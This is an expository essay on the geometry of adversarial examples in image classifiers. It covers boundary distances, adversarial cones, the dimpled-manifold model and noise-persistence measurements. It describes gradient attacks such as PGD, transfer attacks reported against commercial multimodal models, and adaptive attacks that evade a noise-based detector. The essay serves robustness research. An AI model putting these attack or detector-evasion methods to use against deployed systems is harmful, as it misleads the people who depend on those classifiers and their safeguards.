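# Why adversarial examples lie so close to natural inputs: cone-shaped regions, the dimpled manifold model and the curvature of decision boundaries

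## Adversarial examples and the distance to be explained

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered by a small amount to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are photographs. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, may label a picture of a dog correctly, then label it "truck" after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this behaviour in neural networks more than a decade ago, and it persists despite attempts to remove it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

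The unaltered picture is the natural example, and the change that the attacker adds to it is the adversarial perturbation. An explanation must account for how small this perturbation can be. A photograph of a truck differs from a photograph of a dog almost everywhere, yet a change that leaves the dog looking exactly like a dog can make the classifier label it "truck". Two of the proposed explanations are geometric. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann suggested in 2019 that adversarial examples sit in cone-shaped regions surrounded by the correct class. Adi Shamir and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the surface dividing the classes stays close to the thin sheet on which natural images lie, with a slight dimple at each image. Both explanations describe shapes in a space of thousands of dimensions.

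### Images as points, classes as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, here scaled from 0 to 1. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. For MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, n is 28 × 28 = 784. For CIFAR-10, whose colour images show ten kinds of animal and vehicle, n is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. For ImageNet photographs at their usual size, n is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

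A classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. Take a natural example x, its correct class i and some rival class j. The margin function is the difference between the two scores:

F(x) = score of class i − score of class j.

F is positive where the correct class scores higher than the rival and negative where it scores lower. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of points where F = 0. With ten classes, the correct class has nine rivals, each with its own F, and the nearest boundary is the one that matters for an attack.

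"Nearest" depends on how one measures a change. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, and papers usually give it in steps of 1/255 because an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. If no value changes by more than t, the Euclidean length of the change is at most t√n, where n is the number of values. Changing every value by one level therefore gives a Euclidean length of 0.22 on a CIFAR-10 image and 1.52 on an ImageNet image. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

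The boundary distance of an input x is the length of the shortest change that takes x to the decision boundary. There is no closed-form formula for this distance in a deep network, so researchers search for it. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, describes as a repeated step with two parts. The first part moves the image a little in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The second pulls the image back to the nearest permitted point if the total change exceeds the permitted size. An attack runs tens or hundreds of these steps, often from several random starts, and keeps the most damaging result.

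Any perturbation that a search of this kind finds does fool the classifier, so the perturbation's length is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The true distance may be shorter than the measured one.

### How close the boundary comes

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest successful perturbations of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They attacked two copies of ResNet-50, a common network design. One copy had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which means that adversarial examples with their correct labels were part of its training data. Their estimates of the accuracy that remains at each perturbation length are:

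| Perturbation length | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |

For the ordinary network, nearly half of the correctly classified images have a boundary within 0.1, and almost all have one within 0.25. For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues give n/6 as the expected squared distance between two points drawn at random from the cube of possible images. For CIFAR-10 that is 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 23. Photographs are not random points, so this figure only indicates the size of the space. In the right-hand column, the images and the network design are the same but the boundary is several times further away, so the images alone don't force it to be as close as it is in the ordinary network.

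Adversarial examples also lie close to natural inputs in larger and newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained vision networks, each with a simple classifying layer added for 100 ImageNet classes. They allowed perturbations of length up to 0.25. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is about a sixth of one brightness level per value, which is less than an image file can record. After 200 steps of PGD on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, the correct class still outscored the class that had originally scored second on only 8.4% of the images the model had initially classified correctly.

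Those attackers could read the network's gradients. Attacks without that access are harder, but far from impossible. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks, in which the attacker also chooses the wrong answer, on the commercial models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Average success was 4.0% with a maximum change of 4/255, 28.3% with 8/255 and 60.0% with 16/255. These perturbations are much larger than the ones in the table, and the results are better evidence of what an attacker without gradient access can find than of where the boundary is.

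### The first-order distance

A short calculation gives the boundary distance approximately. Close to x, replace F by its best linear approximation. For a small change δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x) · δ,

where the gradient ∇F(x) is the vector of slopes of F, one per input value. Among all changes of length r, the one pointing directly against the gradient lowers F the most, by r‖∇F(x)‖, where the double bars mean Euclidean length. The boundary is where F has fallen to zero, so r‖∇F(x)‖ = F(x), and

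boundary distance ≈ F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖.

If F is exactly linear, the boundary is a hyperplane (a flat surface with n − 1 dimensions) and the formula is exact. A lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves this case and also gives the shortest change, −F(x)∇F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖². For maximum-norm attacks, the same argument works with the sum of the absolute slopes in the denominator. One of the attacks that Scionis and colleagues built uses the estimate to set its initial search radius.

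A decision boundary can be close to an input for three reasons. F(x) may be small, so that the correct class barely leads. The gradient may be large, so that even a comfortable lead disappears within a short distance. Or the linear approximation may be wrong, and the curvature terms it drops bring the boundary nearer than the formula predicts. The first two reasons are hard to separate because multiplying every score by ten makes both the margin and the gradient ten times larger without changing the classifier's decisions. Only their ratio has geometric meaning, so "small margin" and "steep gradient" make sense only relative to some reference, such as the typical margin of the same network.

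How much do the dropped terms matter in practice? Huang and colleagues built their measurements around this question. Their unit is the largest fall in F that the linear formula permits within the allowed length ε, which is ε‖∇F(x)‖. If the starting margin is 1.5 units, the formula predicts that the image survives. They then record two departures from the prediction. The shortfall is the amount by which a single full-length step against the gradient lowers F less than predicted. The drift is the extra fall that a many-step attack achieves beyond that single step. In units of ε‖∇F(x)‖, the margin left after the attack is

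starting margin + shortfall − 1 − drift,

and the image survives if this is positive. With a linear F both departures are zero, and further steps gain nothing over the first.

Lengthening an attack helps much more against some real networks than others. On ViT-B/16, 60.1% of images survived a ten-step attack, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. The same increase in steps lowered the survival rate on DINO ViT-S/16, another vision transformer, by only 2.0 percentage points. In a sample of 600 perturbations, the drift had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the part of the gain that came from moving perpendicular to the initial gradient. Longer attacks on a network like ViT-B/16 therefore succeed by changing direction along the way, and the first-order distance can be badly wrong for such a network.

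This does not show that the decision boundary of ViT-B/16 is sharply curved, which would have to be measured separately. F can be far from linear even when the surface F = 0 is flat. For example, F might fall slowly at first and then steeply, with every surface of equal F a flat plane. These planes can also be tilted relative to one another, in which case the direction that lowers F fastest changes along the way even though each surface is flat.

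### Why random noise misses

Although the boundary is so close, small random noise mostly doesn't cross it. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with adversarial changes on CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Gaussian noise at a budget of 4/255 barely moved the model's internal representation of an image, while adversarial changes at only 1/255 produced representations that changed sharply under mild blurring.

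High-dimensional geometry explains this without assuming a special shape for the boundary. If a random vector in n dimensions has length 1, the squares of its components add up to 1. No direction is favoured, so each square averages 1/n, and the component along any fixed direction, such as the direction to the nearest boundary, is typically about 1/√n. On CIFAR-10 that is 1/55, or 1.8% of the vector's length. Because lengths add by squares, the part of the vector parallel to the boundary has almost the full length.

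If a flat boundary lies at distance 0.3 from a CIFAR-10 image, a little further than the distances in the table, a perturbation of length 0.3 aimed straight at it reaches it. Random noise needs a length of about 0.3 × 55.4 ≈ 17 before its typical component in that direction is 0.3. Noise of that length changes each colour value by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which turns the picture into heavy static. It still crosses the boundary only about one time in six, because half of all random vectors point away from the boundary and many of the others fall short. Noise of length 3, ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation, crosses roughly once in 70 million draws. The contrast grows with the dimension, and at ImageNet size the noise needs a length of 116 for the same boundary distance.

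*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) argues that adversarial changes must be a small subset of all possible changes, since otherwise a few samples of random noise would find one. This is right for changes of a given small length, but it doesn't imply that the wrong-class region is a small pocket or a thin spike. Behind a flat boundary, the wrong class fills half of the entire space, and small random noise still misses it. Small noise around a natural example is therefore harmless in both cases, and we can't tell from this alone whether the region is a cone or has a flat boundary.

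### Curvature, corners and the image manifold

Curvature measures how fast a surface turns. At a point on the boundary, pick a direction that runs along the surface and fit the circle that matches the bend there most closely. The curvature in that direction is one divided by the circle's radius, so a flat surface has curvature zero and a tight bend has a large value. In n dimensions the boundary has n − 1 independent directions, which makes 3,071 principal curvatures on CIFAR-10, and they need not agree in size or even in sign. If v is a unit vector along the boundary and H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, the curvature in direction v is

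−vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

Because the gradient's norm is in the denominator, a steeper gradient brings the boundary nearer to x and, for the same second derivatives, makes it flatter.

The sign of the curvature shows which way the decision boundary bends relative to the input. Suppose natural images are ink dots on a flat sheet of paper and the boundary is a clear film just above one dot, x, with x's own class below the film and the rival class above. Where the film is level, its curvature is zero. Where it sags toward x in a rounded bulge, the curvature is negative and the wrong-class region is convex. Where it closes over x like a dome, the curvature is positive. If the film is pinched into a point aimed at x, the tip is a corner, where the surface changes direction abruptly and no circle fits. Paiton and colleagues use this sign convention and also note a limit on positive curvature. At the boundary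 point nearest to x, a dome's radius must be larger than the distance to x, because a tighter dome would come closer to x somewhere else. If that distance is 0.1, positive curvature can't exceed 10. Negative curvature has no such limit in principle.

The paper in this picture represents the image manifold, the low-dimensional surface on or near which natural images are assumed to lie. Moving along the paper is an on-manifold change, and moving off it at right angles is an off-manifold change. Codimension is the number of independent directions that lead off a surface. It is one for a sheet of paper in a room, but much larger for the image manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of a single class vary in only about 20 dimensions, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. Their nearest-neighbour method tends to underestimate, so 20 is best treated as a lower bound. Even if the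 true figure were ten times higher, a CIFAR-10 image would have more than 2,800 directions leading off the manifold. The decision boundary always has codimension one, so in image space it can pass close to the manifold in many ways that are impossible in a three-dimensional room.

In 2024, Bell and colleagues combined cone-shaped regions and the dimpled manifold model into one account, and called high curvature or sharp corners essential to both. A narrow cone pointing at every natural example would make the distances small, but so would a flat boundary lying very close to the examples. The question is whether the decision boundary comes so close to natural images because it bends sharply or for another reason.

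## The first evidence for cone-shaped regions

Small random noise around a natural example can't distinguish a narrow wrong-class region from a flat boundary, because it reaches neither, but noise around an adversarial example can. If the boundary is flat and the adversarial example has crossed it by a clear margin, small noise should not change the wrong label, just as it doesn't change the right label on the other side. If the wrong-class region is narrow, the same noise should push the example back out. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) made this comparison in *The Odds are Odd* because they wanted a way to detect adversarial examples, and the cone is part of their explanation of why noise makes the examples detectable.

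Most of their geometric measurements use a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, which labels 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3.9% when they attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and a maximum change of 8/255 per value. This is roughly the smallest limit at which nearly every attack succeeds, and it allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. PGD looks for the most damaging change within the limit rather than the shortest one, so these perturbations are much longer than necessary.

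### A nearly straight ray

The last layer of such a network is linear. The layers before it turn the image x into a list of features φ(x), and the score of class j is w_j · φ(x), where w_j is a fixed list of weights. With i as the correct class and j as the rival, the margin function is

F(x) = (w_i − w_j) · φ(x).

Moving the features along w_j − w_i lowers F, while moving them at right angles to it leaves F unchanged, so an attacker who could set the features directly would move them straight along w_j − w_i. Real attackers change pixels instead, and moving in a straight line through image space does not necessarily move the features in a straight line.

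Let Δx be the perturbation that the attack finds for a natural example x. The ray x + tΔx starts at the natural example (t = 0) and passes through the adversarial example (t = 1). Roth and colleagues found that as t increases over the relevant range, the features typically move in the direction w_j − w_i at a nearly constant rate, so F falls at a nearly constant rate too. The features also move much further than they do under random noise of about the same length. In one attack that Roth and colleagues followed well past the adversarial example, the probability of the correct class was still low at t = 10.

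All of this concerns only the straight ray from the attack's starting point to the adversarial example. The attack itself may have taken a winding route between them, as the long attacks on ViT-B/16 do. A steady fall of F along the ray is compatible with almost any shape of boundary to the sides.

To account for the sides of the cone, Roth and colleagues conjectured that adversarial directions should be sensitive to small changes of angle, since otherwise they would be easy to find. They therefore expected the best perturbations to lie inside a cone-like structure, which they named the adversarial cone. Their plot is better evidence than this argument, which is weak by itself because random search also fails to find the way to a perfectly flat boundary.

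### The plot

To draw it, they took a random vector n at right angles to Δx and of about the same length. The two vectors span a plane through the natural example, and at each point of that plane,

x + tΔx + sn, with t from −1 to 2 and s from −1 to 1,

they computed the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. They then averaged over many choices of n. In the resulting picture t runs down the page and s runs across it. The natural example is on the centre line a third of the way down, and the adversarial example is on the same line a third of the way up from the bottom. Around the adversarial example there is a region where the correct class has low probability, and grey bands on both sides mark where the probability rises again. So a sideways step from the adversarial example tends to lead back towards the correct class. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds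 Really Odd?*, drew the same kind of plot for another standard attack on a different CIFAR-10 network, averaging over samples, and got a similar cone.

This picture is an average, so individual wrong-class regions may not look like it. The average is symmetric about the centre line even if every region is lopsided, because n and −n are equally likely. A grey value of 0.4 could mean that the network assigns the correct class a probability of 40% in every direction, or that it assigns the correct class 100% in 40% of directions and some other class 100% in the rest.

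The plot doesn't show where an apex would be either. It averages regions that may begin at different points along their rays, which blurs those points together. Probability also changes gradually across a boundary, at a rate that depends on how steep the scores are, so the edge of a grey band isn't the boundary. The same plot could come from regions with sharp or rounded tips.

### Distances around the adversarial example

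Roth and colleagues checked whether the plot could be explained by adversarial examples having only just crossed the boundary, so that any disturbance sends them back. On average, the wrong class overtakes the correct one 0.43 of the way along the line from the natural to the adversarial example. They also measured the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction with DeepFool, which repeatedly applies the first-order distance formula, and refined the result with a binary search. The mean distance was 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural ones. Since the adversarial examples are slightly further from the boundary, closeness to it does not explain why noise disturbs them rather than the natural ones.

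A flat boundary would have produced a different plot. A random vector of length 1.74 in 3,072 dimensions has a typical component of about 0.03 along any fixed direction. If F were linear around the adversarial example, with the boundary 0.37 away, a random sideways step of length 1.74 would typically change F by about a twelfth of the amount needed to reach the boundary. The probabilities would hardly change, and the plot would show a nearly horizontal edge without the grey bands that close in from the sides. F must therefore be far from linear in the sideways directions, at least on average.

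The distances also show that the attack takes a longer path to the boundary than necessary. If the perturbation is close to its maximum length of 1.74, the crossing at 0.43 of that length is about 0.75 from the natural example, nearly three times the mean boundary distance, so the ray meets the boundary at a slant.

Roth and colleagues also report that an adversarial example's distance to its original is on average 0.075 times its distance to the nearest other image in the data. With smaller budgets of 4/255 and 2/255, the ratio falls to 0.039 and 0.021, so it mostly reflects how large a change the attacker may make. They took the low ratio as a reason to expect noise to favour the original class. That doesn't necessarily follow, because random noise moves the example almost entirely sideways rather than back towards its original. One has to measure whether the space to the sides belongs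 to the correct class.

### The noise test

The detector makes this measurement without access to the correct class. Suppose the network labels an input y. For every other class z, the detector adds noise to the input many times and records the average change in the difference between the scores of z and y. It rescales this average using the mean and spread found for natural images with the same pair of classes. If the result exceeds a threshold for any z, the detector flags the input as adversarial.

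A Taylor expansion shows what the test responds to. For small noise with variance σ² in each input value, the first-order changes cancel, because opposite noise vectors are equally likely, and the average change is approximately

½σ² × (the sum of the second derivatives of the score difference, one for each input value).

Linear scores would give zero, so the test detects bending in the scores, averaged over all directions. A high detection rate is evidence that the scores bend, but it doesn't measure the boundary's curvature, since scores can bend even where the boundary is flat.

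The detection rates are high. For ImageNet the attack had a maximum change of 2/255.

| Data | Network | Clean images flagged | PGD examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
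| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 attack steps. The signature also appears with attacks other than PGD with a maximum-norm limit. On the seven-layer network, the test detected 96.1% of examples from a Euclidean version of PGD and 91.6% of examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. In the Carlini–Wagner case, it also flagged 4.8% of clean images.

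The noise can also be used to recover the image's original class, which tells us more about the geometry than detection does. Roth and colleagues trained a small second classifier on the rescaled averages and used it to relabel the flagged inputs, which raised the WideResNet's accuracy on PGD examples from 2.6% to 92.7%. The scores shift towards the original class in particular, as expected if that class lies to the sides.

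Noise usually doesn't shift the predictions far enough to restore the original label, though. As the noise grows from small to intermediate, the original class's probability rises faster on average than that of its closest competitor, but it never becomes the highest. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, summarise the finding as cones outside which the classifier returns the original class. That is stronger than what Roth and colleagues observed, and it is hard to reconcile with a remark in the same paper that noise quite commonly brings up a third, background class.

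### Labels in the surrounding space

Averaged scores can rise without the label changing, so showing that the decision boundary bends around the adversarial example requires evidence from labels. Some of this evidence is older than the term "adversarial cone".

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, took one handwritten zero from MNIST and made adversarial versions that a network classified as each of the other nine digits. Around each version they sampled 10,000 random points, changing every pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the versions, the network classified a majority of these points as zero. But most of an MNIST image is black, and a black pixel can only get brighter, so the noise doesn't spread evenly around the example. This systematic brightening could move most of the points back across even a flat boundary.

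He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, used a cleaner method. From each CIFAR-10 input they moved outwards in 1,000 random, mutually perpendicular directions until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label. For examples from an attack that minimises the perturbation's length, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. With a flat boundary, at most half of random directions would lead back on average, because a direction and its opposite can't both cross a flat surface. The boundary therefore curves around these examples. The plots of individual directions show one typical image per data set, but the median distances over a larger sample support the same conclusion.

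The result depends on the attack. Examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, kept their wrong label under more noise than the shortest-perturbation examples did, but natural images tolerated even more. In a small test on ImageNet, the regions around these one-step examples looked much more like those around natural images.

### Three meanings of "cone"

The word "cone" runs together three claims about the wrong-class region, and the evidence for them is uneven.

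"Cone-shaped" can mean that only a narrow set of directions from the natural example leads to the wrong class. There is plenty of evidence for this. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the boundary is nearest in adversarial directions, and further away in random directions than in directions towards other classes. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise describes the boundary as close in a few directions and further away in most. But a flat boundary also has this property. If it lies at distance d, the directions that reach it within length r form an exact circular cone around the shortest path, with a half-angle of arccos(d/r). For the earlier example of a flat boundary at distance 0.3 and noise of length 3, the half-angle is 84 degrees. A cone that wide contains nearly half of all directions in three dimensions, but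 almost none in the input space of CIFAR-10.

A narrow adversarial region can still span many directions. From each natural example, Paiton and colleagues searched for a series of adversarial directions, each as short as possible and perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For the ordinary ResNet-50, even the tenth direction reached the boundary within a distance of 0.25 on 89% of the correctly classified images. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they extended the series to fifty directions. They take this as evidence against the ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. Fifty directions out of 3,072 are still few enough for random noise to miss, since on average they contain less than 2% of a random vector's squared length.

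A cone in the ordinary sense also widens with distance from its tip. The outline in the averaged plot suggests widening, but little else supports it. Establishing this would require measuring the width of individual regions at several points along their rays. A noise test at a single point isn't enough, because sideways steps from inside a tube of constant width would also return to the correct class.

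The remaining claim, enclosure, is that the correct class surrounds the adversarial example in most random directions. The detector and the direction-by-direction measurements of He and colleagues bear on this claim, which is the best supported of the three for examples from standard attacks. Enclosure doesn't require the region to widen, since a tube or a sealed pocket also encloses a point. A flat boundary gives narrowness without enclosure. To stay within this evidence, an adversarial cone can be defined as a wrong-class region that one enters along the adversarial direction and leaves by moving sideways in random directions. How much the boundary must bend to form such a region is a separate question.

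### Examples without the signature

When Roth and colleagues tried their test against an attacker who knew about it, the detection rate on the WideResNet fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images flagged. Hosseini and colleagues later showed that adversarial examples without this noise signature exist within the same limit of 8/255, as did *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

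The cone therefore describes the examples that standard attacks find, not all adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues add that standard attacks tend to produce examples that are either unusually close to the boundary or misclassified with unusually high confidence, so the detection rates partly reflect what those attacks optimize for. Still, examples without the signature don't show that the boundary is flat where it comes closest to the natural example. The limit allows perturbations more than six times as long as the mean boundary distance, so a wrong-class region could be narrow at its nearest point and wide further in, still within the limit.

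## Persistence under random noise

Roth and colleagues' noise test measures changes in a network's scores, which can be large even when the label stays the same. Bell and colleagues instead add random noise to an input many times, count how often the classifier still returns the class it gave the original input, and increase the noise until that label no longer holds. The noise level at which this happens is the input's persistence. Adversarial examples mostly have lower persistence than natural ones, which Bell and colleagues take as strong evidence that adversarial examples lie inside "cones or high curvature regions". Judging that inference requires knowing what persistence a flat boundary would produce.

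### Definition and measurement

The noise is Gaussian and changes each input value independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An input x is (γ, σ)-stable if the model gives at least a fraction γ of its noisy copies the same class as x. Its γ-persistence is the largest σ* for which x is (γ, σ)-stable at every σ below σ*. Bell and colleagues use γ = 0.7 in their tables, so their persistence values are the noise levels up to which at least 70% of the copies keep the class of x, which for an adversarial example is the wrong class.

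They estimate it by bisection:

1. Start with a lower noise level of 0.5 and an upper one of 1.5.
2. Halve the lower level until at least 70% of the noisy copies keep the label, and double the upper level until at most 70% do.
3. Test the midpoint. If more than 70% of the copies keep the label there, the midpoint becomes the new lower level, and otherwise the new upper level.
4. Repeat until the share is close enough to 70%.

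The bisection assumes that the share only falls as the noise grows. The definition requires the label to persist at every noise level below σ*, but the bisection tests only some of those levels. If the share dips below 70% under small noise and recovers under larger noise, the bisection can miss the dip and return too high a value for σ*.

### What a flat boundary predicts

Suppose an input lies at distance d from a single flat boundary. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the input across, and that component is a bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the space has. The share of copies that keep the label is therefore

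Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than z. Φ reaches 0.7 at z = 0.524, so

0.7-persistence = d/0.524 ≈ 1.91d.

The formula is the same on both sides of the boundary, so a natural example and an adversarial example at equal distances from a flat boundary have equal persistence. If their distances differ, the closer one has less persistence.

With ten classes, an input can have up to nine boundaries around it. If they are all flat and the nearest is at distance d, the chance that noise crosses at least one of them is at most 9 × (1 − Φ(d/σ)), which is below 30% when σ is below 0.55d. Flat boundaries therefore give a persistence between 0.55d and 1.91d, whatever the angles between them. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the lower limit drops to 0.29d.

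A persistence below this range would prove that the boundaries around the input are not all flat. The test requires measuring the distance d to the boundary for the same examples. Bell and colleagues designed persistence as an alternative to measuring this distance, so their numbers have to be interpreted without it.

### Units

The published figures need converting before they can be compared with distances. Bell and colleagues report the size of an adversarial change as its "distortion", its Euclidean length divided by √n. A distortion of 0.10 on MNIST, where √n is 28, is a length of 2.8. Persistence is also a per-value figure, and noise with standard deviation σ has a length close to σ√n.

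The tables may list variances rather than standard deviations. Bell's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), includes the same experiments and describes a search over the standard deviation σ, but the program printed in its appendix searches over the variance σ² and returns a variance. If that program produced the tables, the standard deviations are the square roots of the entries.

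The ImageNet entries make this plausible. For VGG16, an older convolutional network, natural examples have an average persistence of 0.0146. If that is a standard deviation, noise with a length of 5.7 changes the label of a typical image about 30% of the time. The adversarial changes have an average length of 6.0, so random noise would be nearly as harmful as an attack, which contradicts most of what is known about it. If 0.0146 is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.12 and the noise has a length of 47, which is much easier to believe. Differences in pixel scaling could also explain the discrepancy.

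The rest of this section treats the table entries as standard deviations, as the tables label them, and gives the variance reading where it changes something. If the entries are variances, taking square roots would shrink the gaps between them but keep their order. There are no corrected numbers. Bell repeats both tables unchanged, and the abstract of the journal version, published in February 2025, makes the same claims as before.

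### Handwritten digits

Bell and colleagues trained fourteen networks on MNIST and attacked them with L-BFGS, an optimization method used here to search for the shortest change that leads to a chosen wrong class. They averaged over 300 natural and 300 adversarial examples per network. In this selection from their results, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and distortions have been converted to lengths.

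| Network | Test accuracy | Length of adversarial change | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer, λ = 0.0001 | 92.09% | 3.4 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| No hidden layer, λ = 0.01 | 90.77% | 5.0 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| No hidden layer, λ = 1 | 86.89% | 7.8 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 97.31% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 97.61% | 2.4 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
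| Convolutional, 2 channels | 95.94% | 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.36% | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 98.96% | 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.0836 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22% | 2.8 | 0.793 | 0.0929 |

In the convolutional networks, natural examples tolerate much more noise than adversarial ones, with more than eight times as much at 512 channels (about three times if the entries are variances). The difference is small in the fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and in those without a hidden layer, adversarial examples tolerate more noise than natural ones.

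The reversed cases are a useful check because a network without a hidden layer has linear scores, apart from a final step that sets negative scores to zero, so its boundaries are essentially flat pieces. Long persistence in such a network means only that the attack went far past the boundary. In the most heavily penalized network, a persistence of 12.22 corresponds to a distance of 6.4 behind a single flat boundary, and the changes have an average length of 7.8. Bell takes the high persistence as a sign that these networks lack the sharp conical regions found in more complicated ones, which is surely right for a nearly linear classifier.

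But the same rows suggest that adversarial examples can be close to natural inputs without such regions. The attack's perturbations had an average length of 3.4 on the lightly penalized linear network, the same as on the convolutional network with 4 channels and not much more than the 2.8 on the one with 512. These lengths are only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, but the attack reached the linear network's flat boundaries within about the same distance as the convolutional networks' boundaries, whatever shape those have.

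Bell and colleagues also consider the table consistent with larger networks having more curved boundaries, but the convolutional rows don't fit this well. Persistence rises from 0.027 with 2 channels to 0.0929 with 512, when more curvature should have lowered it. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference between the two families of networks either. The layer sizes imply roughly 21,000 weights for the 2-channel network and about 199,000 for the network with two hidden layers of 200 units, yet persistence is twenty times higher in the larger one. The type of network seems to affect persistence more than its size does.

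The 2-channel network has a natural persistence of 3.33, several times higher than that of any other convolutional network. A few images could account for this, because persistence has no upper limit. For example, if a network classifies heavy noise as an "8", a picture of an 8 may keep its label at any noise level and raise the average.

### Stopping just over the line

By the flat-boundary formula, an adversarial example with a persistence of 0.0929 could lie 0.049 past a single flat boundary, or as far as 0.17 past the nearest of nine flat boundaries. (If 0.0929 is a variance, these distances become 0.16 and 0.56.) The attack's changes have an average length of 2.8, so the single-boundary case requires an overshoot of less than 2% of that length. This would be unremarkable for an attack that looks for the shortest change, because a perfect attack of that kind would end exactly on the boundary,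 where persistence is zero whatever the boundary's shape.

The large gap in the convolutional rows could therefore come from where L-BFGS stops. However, Bell describes the examples from this attack as misclassified with high confidence, which is some evidence against that explanation. If the margin function F fell at a steady rate along the whole path, an overshoot of 2% would leave the two classes nearly tied. High confidence would require F to fall much more steeply just after the crossing than before it. That can happen, and Bell's description covers the method in general, not the 300 examples behind each average, so either explanation could still account for the MNIST table.

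Roth and colleagues ruled out the overshoot explanation for their own adversarial examples, which were no closer to the nearest boundary than natural ones. But they attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD, which is not designed to stop at the boundary. Their result therefore has little bearing on L-BFGS on MNIST. It is more relevant to the ImageNet experiments of Bell and colleagues, which include PGD attacks.

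Attackers can also make adversarial examples persistent. The OPTMARGIN attack, built by He and colleagues, produces examples that keep their wrong label under small perturbations, although the decision boundaries further out still differ from those around natural images. Low persistence therefore occurs only with certain attacks on certain networks.

### Noise that leaves the space of images

The natural and adversarial columns also describe regions of very different sizes. At a persistence of 0.793, the noise has a length of about 22 on MNIST, eight times the length of the adversarial changes. Two points drawn at random from the cube of possible images are about 11 apart. Noise this strong pushes about 60% of the black pixels outside the permitted range from 0 to 1, so most of the noisy copies are not valid images.

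For the adversarial examples, the corresponding noise has a length of 2.6, close to that of the perturbation, so their persistence describes the neighbourhood that the attack has just passed through. The persistence of natural examples describes how the network classifies inputs far from the data, where training did not constrain it. A large ratio between the two could therefore change considerably if the network classified these distant noisy inputs differently, even if every boundary within reach of an attack stayed where it was.

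### ImageNet and the drop at the boundary

The ImageNet experiments used photographs of goldfinches, two pretrained networks and six attacks aimed at up to 28 other classes. For VGG16, average persistence was 0.0146 for natural examples and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. For AlexNet, an older network, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049.

An overshoot is less plausible here. The basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD, changed inputs by an average distance of 7.0 on VGG16, and the resulting examples had a persistence of 0.0012. If all boundaries were flat, the nearest would be within 0.004 of the adversarial example, or within 0.12 if the entries are variances. An attack could end up this close if it met the boundary at a very shallow angle and then moved almost parallel to it. Otherwise, a fixed-budget attack that keeps raising the wrong class's score should end up further past the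 boundary.

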